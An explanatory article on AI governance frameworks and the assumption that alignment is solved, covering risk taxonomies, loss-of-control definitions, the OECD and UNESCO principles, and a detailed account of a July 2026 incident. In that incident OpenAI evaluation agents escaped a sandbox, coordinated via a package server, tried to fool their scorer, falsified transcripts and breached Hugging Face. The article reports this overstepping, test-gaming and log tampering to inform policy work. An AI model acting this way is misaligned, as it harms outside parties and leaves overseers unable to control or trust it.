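# AI governance frameworks and the assumption that alignment is solved

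## What it means for a framework to assume alignment

AI governance frameworks are the laws, technical standards, codes of practice and statements of principle through which governments, international bodies and companies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some are legally binding, and many are voluntary. Most list the harms their drafters expect and set out measures against them. Many drafters treated an AI system as a tool that does what its makers and users want unless it malfunctions or someone misuses it. Others also allowed for the possibility that the system itself might act against the people who run it. This choice affects what a framework requires and which of its measures would still work if the tool assumption turns out to be wrong.

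The tool picture assumes that AI systems are aligned, meaning that their goals and behaviour match what their developers and users intend. The alignment problem is the difficulty of building such systems, and a version of it occurs in ordinary work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for delivering every parcel within the day, and counts a parcel as delivered once the driver scans its barcode at the address. The company wants parcels delivered but rewards scans, so a driver can scan each barcode at the door, keep the parcels and collect the bonus. The company's records would then show every parcel as delivered, even though no customer had received one.

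AI developers face the same gap because they mostly train a system's behaviour rather than write it out line by line. The system tries things, a scoring rule or a human judge rates the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. DeepMind (2020) described an AI agent that was learning to grasp an object from human feedback but instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the human evaluator. Even a correct score may not be enough. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

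Misalignment in today's models seems to come largely from training that rewards answers people approve of. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) identifies this as the main cause in the 13 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) it covers. One result is flattery, which worsened with longer reasoning. None of this requires malice or consciousness. Chin and colleagues use an AI's "goals" to mean what it reliably works towards, much as people say a corporation "wants" profit.

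Developers and users may also want different things. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a model that refuses a user's request because of its training is aligned with its developer but, on that occasion, out of the user's control.

### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system for a bad purpose. Malfunction is harm from a system that fails at its task through error, bias or unreliability, without pursuing another goal. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues a goal its developers and users did not intend, whether or not it hides this.

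Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, draw similar lines by asking who, if anyone, is the adversary. When a hacker gets an AI's help to attack critical infrastructure, the adversary is the hacker. When an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, there is no adversary at all. But suppose a system gives its overseers confident answers that survive their checks, although the system has the information that the answers are wrong. Then the adversary is the AI. (Harms that arise from many people, organisations and systems interacting, with no single one at fault, form a fourth group in the paper.)

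Sorting harms this way is useful because the remedies differ. Developers fight misuse by vetting users, training models to refuse harmful requests, and guarding the model against theft, all of which keep dangerous abilities away from bad actors. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual roll-out, deals with most mistakes. Neither approach does much about a system that is pursuing goals its developers did not intend, because vetting users does not change the model, and a test will not reveal a fault if the system adapts its behaviour to the test.

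A framework that guards only against misuse assumes a kind of alignment. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, observe that misuse "presupposes a kind of alignment", since the system has to serve its ill-intentioned user. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier, which makes sense because a system that follows instructions well will also follow harmful ones well.

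Some cases are harder to classify than the definitions suggest. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a self-driving car that speeds recklessly because going 30 miles an hour over the limit gives it the best chance of arriving on time. The car has the right destination but uses a means nobody would have approved, and they count this as misalignment. Terminology also varies. Bengio and colleagues list loss of control under malfunctions, while *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats misalignment as one kind of malfunction and calls the rest "pure malfunctions". So the word "malfunction" in a framework's risk taxonomy, its list of expected harms and their origins, does not show whether the drafters had misalignment in mind.

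### Loss of control

In the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the code's fuller text, which lists misalignment, deception and resistance to goal modification among the possible sources.

According to Uuk and colleagues, alignment is sufficient for control because a system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives will stay controllable. Alignment is not necessary for control, because strong enough safety measures might control a misaligned system. Whether any measures would be strong enough for a highly capable system is disputed.

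Definitions of loss of control vary. Stix and colleagues compared the EU code's definition with that of the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which described systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". They applied both to a real case in which a coding system wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This is arguably a loss of control under the code, since the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the report, since people regained control easily. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still and includes a system that merely "behaves contrary to its instruction". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) reserves the term for cases where a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes.

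Part of the disagreement goes away if loss of control comes in degrees. Stix and colleagues propose three: deviation, which causes some harm and is easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and ends in human extinction. They acknowledge that their evidence is thin. In the 130 works they reviewed, only 12 passages described a scenario concretely enough for them to estimate its economic cost.

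A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate describes two ways people could lose control of an AI system. In the active route, the system undermines human control. In the passive route, people stop exercising proper oversight because the system's decisions are too fast or opaque, or because they trust it too much, and this can happen even if the system is aligned.

Chin and colleagues have a more basic complaint, which is that writers on loss of control rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Someone in control needs to be able to choose and revise goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs their plans. The parts of their operation must also work toward roughly the same ends. So people can lose control without any AI gaining it.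 For example, courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence have lost some of their ability to do justice, even though no AI is deciding cases.

This definition is a useful correction because it requires specifying who has lost control, and of what. But it is so broad that it covers losses of control from long before AI existed, as well as those that a perfectly obedient system could cause. The EU code's narrower wording is better for judging whether a framework would cope with a system that works against its operators.

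### The controllability assumption

The controllability assumption is the premise, stated or not, that an AI system will not work against the people and safeguards meant to direct it. Lawyers have begun to state it explicitly. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examined British rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services, along with the EU's AI Act, and found that regulators had designed their approaches on the assumption that humans exercise control. A regulated firm must identify its risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failures and correct them, and each step needs a person who knows what the system is doing and can intervene.

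AI agents make all of this harder. The user sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means and acts directly on outside systems, for instance by making payments. Its actions are hard to foresee, and its explanations of them may be plausible but false. Training may even encourage it to find ways around monitoring. Reed and colleagues worry mostly about unpredictability, which is a milder problem than opposition. A firm can handle an erratic system by watching it more closely, but this helps much less if the system behaves well only when it is watched.

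Frameworks assume alignment in three ways. In the simplest, drafters leave out misalignment and attribute every harm they list to a person or an error.

In the second form, frameworks mention misalignment but rely on safeguards that work only if the system cooperates. This form is the easiest to miss because the text does acknowledge the problem. In 2023, for example, the UK signed the Bletchley declaration on AI safety, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Guidance for British regulators the following year, quoted by the House of Lords Library, said it was vital to be able to intervene in a system's operations and potentially interrupt them. An off switch is useful, but the guidance assumes that the system will not interfere with it.

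In the third form, the drafters drop the assumption and plan for the possibility that those safeguards fail. Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence. In the first, they try to train an aligned model. In the second, they assume the first has failed and treat the model as computer security staff treat an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting what it can access.

### Why silence proves little

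A framework that never mentions misalignment may be about something else. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The media call all of them "AI legislation", though their subjects range from deepfakes to biased decision-making to rogue AI. A deepfake law has no reason to discuss systems that resist shutdown. Likewise, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy and copyright from their 2026 edition to concentrate on emerging risks, but that doesn't mean they think bias is solved.

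A framework may also leave out misalignment simply because it is old. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, both predate the widespread deployment of agents that have lasting memory and can use tools on their own. Newer frameworks can have the same gap because drafters borrow from older texts. Aspen Digital traced legal definitions of AI back to their origins and found that lawmakers often reuse them wholesale, with little visibility into the assumptions behind them. Drafters may also have covered misalignment in another document. The EU lists loss of control as a systemic risk in its code of practice, so an assessment of the AI Act alone would miss part of the EU's approach.

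Or they may have found the evidence too weak to legislate on, which was defensible for a time. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That phrase describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of the risk. The systems in those studies also date from mid-2025 or earlier.

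Better evidence that a framework assumes alignment is that its safeguards work only if the AI is aligned. Reading policy for unstated premises is an established practice; *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) reviews scholarship that looks for the "often inexplicit" rationales behind technology policy. A pattern across many texts is also stronger evidence than a gap in one. *Mind The Gap* (2026) surveys eleven laws, guidelines and policy papers from four continents and concludes that their failure to fit agentic AI is neither isolated nor incidental. However, these texts date from around the same time, which could explain much of the pattern.

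### Five questions

Five questions bring out what a framework presupposes. They work equally well on a statute, a technical standard or a company policy.

1. Can the system itself be the source of a threat? Shah and colleagues earn a yes, since one of their risk areas has the AI as the adversary. A law against deepfakes earns a no, and quite properly, because the wrongdoer it has in view is a person.

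2. Do the safeguards work if the system works against them? They do not if human oversight, meaning a person's power to watch, understand, overrule or stop a system, depends on the system's own account of what it is doing. They have a better chance if they sit outside the model, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends for agents. Permissions are the simplest case. Stix and colleagues advise giving a system only the authorisations its task requires, and a coding agent with no authority to delete a production database will have trouble wiping it, whatever it is pursuing. The answer is still only as good as the barrier, since an agent skilled at hacking may find a way to grant itself what its operators withheld.

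3. Could a system that behaves differently when tested pass the required tests? Here a yes is the bad answer. Tests look at capability, what a model can do, and at propensity, what it tends to do, and a model that recognises a test could distort either result. Uuk and colleagues call it sandbagging when a model deliberately underperforms on a capability test. A rule that a developer can satisfy by asking the model about itself gets a yes, because a deceptive model passes as easily as an honest one. A rule gets closer to a no if it demands tests of deceptive behaviour in realistic settings and then monitoring after release, as the same researchers recommend. A firm no is out of reach for now: none of their 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to carry over to real deployment.

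4. Do duties begin before release? The UK's 2023 principles get a no, since according to the House of Lords Library they regulate the use of AI and not the technology itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has proposed a law that would get a yes, with compulsory testing of general-purpose systems before deployment. It matters how long before. Developers test and use models inside the company well ahead of any launch, and it was during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A duty that starts on the eve of release comes too late for that.

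5. What must happen once control has failed? A yes here means that somebody has a duty to contain the system, and a no means that the framework has run out. Liability by itself amounts to a no. When the Dutch tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate in its automated fraud scoring, the data protection regulator rejected the defence, as Reed and colleagues recount. That settles who answers for the harm, but it gives nobody a way to stop a system that is still running. Proposals that the research organisation RAND made to the British government in 2025 come much closer to a yes. They would have developers prepare escalation procedures and rapid containment measures, and have governments consider compulsory reporting. All of that depends on somebody noticing in time, and Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents may be impossible to detect, to trace to a cause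 or to recover from.

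## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and other evidence of misalignment

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. Agents in the test escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Nobody had asked them to, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice. Most earlier evidence of misalignment came from experiments researchers staged to look for it. This time the agents compromised a real company's security, and both companies and a team of outside investigators published detailed accounts.

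### The evaluation and the message board

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent, meaning one copy of a model working on one task, has to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from helping with cyberattacks. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer without direct internet access, but all the agents could install software through a shared internal package server.

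The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness cannot be exploited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

The trouble had begun in training two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 12 May an agent needed a file that it could not reach, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server, and around that time an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents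 were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

On the evening of 8 July an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents on the rebuilt server and realised it could leave them messages in folder names. Within hours more than 50 agents were posting messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without hacking anything, but they thought they could not use it. They had read the ExploitGym paper, so they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to deceive this check, but OpenAI's version did not include it, and they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

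### The attack

On 9 July an agent with a large computing budget took over much of the coordination and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to swap the programs they had to attack for easier ones. Others worked on altering their own records or interfering with the grading.

The next day an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July the agent that had found the credentials found a way to get files from Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects and joined in, and by that afternoon one of them was running its own commands on the servers. By the end, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers, taken credentials and some internal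 data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped abruptly. The outside investigators suspect that an external process killed them but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Discovery and disclosure

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through a detection system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had driven from start to finish. The company did not know whose system it was, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked them, because a log full of attack commands looks much like an attack. This slowed the staff down, and they switched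 to a model they could run on their own machines. The agents that carried out the attack were running with most safeguards against misuse turned off.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. By then, OpenAI's agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials the same day. On 20 July, responders searching the agents' files found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

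OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July. A week later it added that the more capable of the two models was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. More details followed in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, and on 26 August OpenAI and the outside investigators each published a full report.

### The outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, carried out the independent investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days at OpenAI's premises, a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records what an agent did and its chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote out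 before acting. Statements about what the agents believed or wanted are based on that written reasoning.

They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of the internal prototype. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers could already use, though with safeguards that the test left out.

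Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, whereas OpenAI had said in July that they were after the test's solutions. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other runs. The scorer was the main aim for about 60. Some also wanted to help the other agents, and a few ran experiments to get results useful to the group, even though doing so was likely to wreck their own task. In an interview for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it.

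The investigation had serious limits, most of which the investigators disclosed. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and set the dates they could examine. The investigators could not run the internal prototype, and they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how training had produced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues made their three visits between 29 July and 16 August, while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way.

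The material was also far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it read. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out. The percentages on motive come from this analysis, and nobody had time to check them closely. The broader finding is more secure because OpenAI reached a similar one. OpenAI found that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face to learn about the scorer days after they had the correct flag.

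### Facts that matter for governance

No person ordered the attack. The instructions limited agents to the specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used another route. A law that punishes people for launching cyberattacks would be hard to apply here because it would be hard to identify an attacker. OpenAI is still responsible for much of what happened, since it asked its models to hack, removed their filters and let the tests continue after the June alert.

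The agents also began to take permission from one another. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Human oversight that relies on agents to ask or report would have failed in July, although the agents were not deliberately hiding from people.

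No customer had the model that did most of the damage. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it, and only for research. Duties that begin when a company releases a model would therefore not have applied to it, however strict they were. (Whether any existing law required OpenAI to report the incident depends on European and Californian rules that do reach inside companies.)

Agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. Every case they found was a small and obvious test, though subtler cases would have been harder to spot. OpenAI stated that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied, unless its monitors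 use a separate record, and neither account resolves the discrepancy.

The agents' reasoning shows that they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and both investigations found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. This makes the motive less alarming, but auditors and regulators rely on logs to investigate incidents, and a false entry misleads them even if it was meant only for the scorer.

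### Was it only poor containment?

Some readers of these accounts see mainly a security failure. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that 17,600 agent actions "do not make a rogue AI" and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. The system let agents that were supposed to work alone write messages on a shared server. OpenAI did not monitor the models' chain of thought in this test, though it does so in much of its other work. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found after the incident that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

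The models were also doing something close to what OpenAI had asked. OpenAI had told them to hack, given many of them impossible tasks and trained the prototype to be persistent. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever the agent sent a potentially destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

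All of this helps to explain how the agents got out and why the damage was not worse, but not why they tried. The agents had been given an explicit limit on what they were allowed to do, and their reasoning shows that they understood it. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few agents recognised the same limit and refused to take part, so the task did not force the others to continue. This was misalignment in the sense of pursuing something that developers and users did not intend.

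OpenAI also found evidence of misalignment when it reviewed a training run that contributed to the prototype. Elaborate cheating and probing beyond the task's boundaries became more common during the run. Training rewarded some of this behavior and so reinforced it, although OpenAI had not intended to. In one example, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score.

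The hundredfold reduction is good evidence that safeguards help, but it comes from preliminary experiments and is not a reduction to zero. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, and only one was needed to start the message board and one to find the credentials. A company that relied on containment alone would have to keep improving it as its models got better at finding holes. Cotra told Axios that focusing solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months.

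The incident was a failure of both containment and alignment, and OpenAI's technical report treats it as both. The misalignment was limited, however. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the published reasoning suggests a plan to harm people or escape human control for good. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent dropped the idea. These limits make the incident less frightening, but they were unreliable, since the agent that objected to the email had found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's files.

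### Evidence from other systems

The July incident was the most serious case made public, but there were others. A day before OpenAI admitted its role, it said it had paused a different unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

METR was already collecting such cases before July. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. It documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These included sandbox escapes, faked results and attempts to hide what the agents had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR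 concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running list, records 44 incidents involving more than one developer. Of these, 25 involve both overstepping a task and some form of deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. The list does not show how common such behaviour is, because companies run enormous numbers of agents and nobody knows how many cases went unrecorded. No agent on the list effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if companies had applied it. In July OpenAI had not applied such monitoring to the evaluation in question,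 and agents there had begun to falsify their records, though only in small tests.

Both investigations of the July incident also depended on agents that wrote down what they were doing and why. If a future model behaved like the July agents without writing out its thoughts, investigators would find it much harder to learn why.

### How strong is the case for loss of control?

Two broad reviews published in 2026 were more cautious. In February, Bengio and colleagues saw early signs of the abilities that loss of control would require, but judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause it. That was reasonable given the evidence at the time, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. Loss of control also requires more than misalignment, since a system can pursue the wrong goal without being able to escape its operators for long.

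The second review, by Uuk and colleagues, appeared in October. It grouped its 19 studies under eight properties that loss of control would require, and three of the authors rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, how much of the property it covered and whether its results would carry over to real use. They judged six of the properties weakly plausible and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, weakly implausible. They rated autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running, "speculative" because the only two studies of it disagreed.

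Those studies cover systems only up to mid-2025, so the October review does not cover the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The review also notes that researchers may never get realistic evidence on the most dangerous properties, because running the necessary experiments would be irresponsible. The July incident accidentally provided some evidence of that kind.

The attack is most relevant to reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. One study in the review trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote the code that determined their own reward. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate it. Uuk and colleagues said the main uncertainty was whether models would do such things outside experiments designed to elicit them. The prototype learned to cheat during ordinary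 training and then did so on a large scale in a routine evaluation. Impossible tasks and missing safeguards made this more likely, but OpenAI had not set them up to provoke cheating.

The evidence on other properties is less clear. The July agents worked out that they were in a test, found the paper describing it and planned around the scorer, but they were wrong about how the scorer worked. Their behavior still suggests more situational awareness than the review found in older models. Several agents also agreed to experiments that they expected to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. This conflicts with the expectation that misaligned agents will prioritize self-preservation, although agents that will sacrifice themselves for a group may be no easier to control.

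By December 2026 there was strong evidence that frontier models can be misaligned in ways that harm outsiders, but much weaker evidence that people could permanently lose control of one. Hugging Face shut the agents out within days of the break-in, and OpenAI had stopped all use of the prototype by 25 July. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, the incident probably falls between a deviation, which is easy to contain, and a bounded loss of control, which is hard but possible to contain. Luck made the incident easier to contain, since the main coordinators stopped running before anyone had tried to stop them.

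## The OECD principles and the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics

Governments agreed on two general statements of AI principles well before the attack on Hugging Face. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021 with a much longer recommendation on AI ethics. Both texts are voluntary and treat AI mainly as something that people use well or badly. Worries about people losing control of AI systems led the OECD to add a clause in 2024 on stopping systems that misbehave, but UNESCO's text has no such clause.

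### What governments agreed to

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone involved in AI, on matters such as human rights, safety and accountability, and five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and job training. It drew on preparatory work by more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but countries that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. By December 2023, 46 countries had adhered, including non-members of the OECD such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore.

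The principles have had more influence than their legal status suggests. In a report on their first five years, the OECD (2024) noted that the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention had both adopted its definition of an AI system. Some governments told the OECD that the principles were hard to put into practice because they were so general.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) has more than 130 paragraphs and covers subjects from gender equality to endangered languages. Member states apply it "on a voluntary basis". When journalists raised its voluntary status at the adoption, UNESCO officials replied that the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021).

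The United States, where OpenAI is based, was not a UNESCO member at the time. It rejoined in about 2023 (Michigan Public, 2025) and will leave again on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). It remains an OECD member.

### The OECD's clause on stopping a system

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The system does this "for explicit or implicit objectives", wording that the OECD clarified in 2023. An implicit objective can be one that nobody chose, as with the agent that learned to go to a coin's usual spot whether or not the coin was there. The definition therefore allows for misalignment, although most of the principles concern what people do with AI.

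In its 2019 provision on human oversight, the OECD asked for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". In 2024 it changed this phrase to "human agency and oversight" and said the safeguards should address risks from "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse", all of which start with a user. The accompanying report mentioned that AI systems can adapt and learn, but only as a reason people might put them to new uses.

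The same revision added the clause on stopping a system. Where appropriate, people should have a safe way to override, repair or decommission an AI system that threatens to do undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The 2019 version of this principle required systems to function safely, even under misuse or in adverse conditions, but had no provision for stopping one that did not. The OECD explained the addition by pointing to discussions of the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems" at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit.

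The phrase "undesired behaviour" is useful because it describes what the system does, so an operator can act without first establishing whether a user misused the system, a component failed or training produced the wrong goal. The operator can also act when there is only a risk of harm.

Loss of control is still marginal in the text as a whole. The risks the OECD names in its accountability principle are harmful bias and threats to human rights, safety, security, privacy, labour rights and intellectual property. When it asked governments about the main risks of advanced AI, most chose cybersecurity threats and disinformation, though its chart covers only seven respondents. Governments did rate aligning AI systems' objectives with human values as an important priority, behind governance, responsible use and people's safety. One said more work might be needed to find out how well the principles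 deal with frontier systems.

### What stopping a system presupposes

The clause calls for people to be able to stop or fix the system but does not specify how. Whether they can depends partly on how the system responds. An override works only if the system obeys it or cannot get around it. To repair a system, developers have to find the fault and remove it, but in one experiment reviewed by Uuk and colleagues, further training did not fully remove a model's tendency to tamper with its own reward. To decommission a system, people have to know everywhere it is running.

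An everyday case shows the difficulty with overrides. The United Nations University recounts a report by a security researcher at Meta who had assigned an AI agent to handle an email inbox. The agent began deleting messages and did not stop when told to. This may have been an error rather than resistance, but either way the stop command was a message that the agent had to act on. Cutting off its access to the inbox would not have depended on the agent's cooperation.

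In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel of 40 experts noted that AI systems in controlled experiments had overridden their own safety instructions to avoid shutdown, Rudaw reported. The panel concluded that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Such experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

A government could read the OECD clause strictly and require a shutdown mechanism that works even when the system opposes it. The wording also allows a developer to install an off switch, try it on a cooperative system and consider the requirement met, because the OECD does not ask anyone to test the mechanism against resistance. *Mind The Gap*, which surveys eleven instruments, including the OECD principles, warns that frameworks poorly suited to agents can create safe harbours for the design decisions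 that determine whether an agent causes harm.

The OECD's later work on agents has not filled this gap. Its February working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), compares definitions and gives figures on uptake. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an OECD article about the paper, leaves the question of where safeguards would be most effective to future research. The OECD (2026) has also issued guidance on due diligence for responsible AI, which builds on the revised principles. The principles have not changed since May 2024.

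Singapore, which adheres to the OECD principles, has given the matter more prominence. In the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a companion report on managing the risks of agents treats "interruptibility" and "human oversight" as separate principles. The distinction is useful because a person can watch an agent closely without having a reliable way to interrupt it.

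### UNESCO's clauses on human control

UNESCO's strongest provision on control is that "final human determination should apply" where a decision may be a matter of life and death, or where its effects are "irreversible or difficult to reverse". A separate clause adds that, "as a rule", people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The rule is stricter in health care, where humans should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment.

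Leaving the final decision to a human works well for a system that makes a recommendation and waits. If a hospital's software recommends a treatment, a doctor can reject it. But an agent may take hundreds of small actions before anyone looks, and one of them may be irreversible, such as deleting a database. A human can make the final decision on that action only if someone recognises it in advance, and often only the agent can do that.

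UNESCO allows people to rely on AI systems where these work better, but only humans may decide to "cede control in limited contexts". This rule is clear about who may hand over control, but it doesn't apply to a system that takes control without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

UNESCO treats human oversight largely as a matter of responsibility. It asks states to ensure that a person or an existing legal entity, such as a company, always bears ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system. Oversight includes public supervision of those who build and use AI, as well as a person supervising a machine. UNESCO also says that an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability" and that states should not give AI systems legal personality. These are sound rules about who must answer for harm, but people can remain fully responsible for a system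 they no longer control.

### The five questions

Since 2024, the OECD principles have recognised, with qualifications, that an AI system can itself be the source of a threat, because undesired behaviour can come from the system. The UNESCO recommendation largely does not. Its category of "unwanted harms" is broad enough to include misalignment, but its specific concerns are mostly biased data, harmful uses and unequal access. Its long-term concern is that AI could challenge people's "special sense of experience and agency", which is about how humans see themselves.

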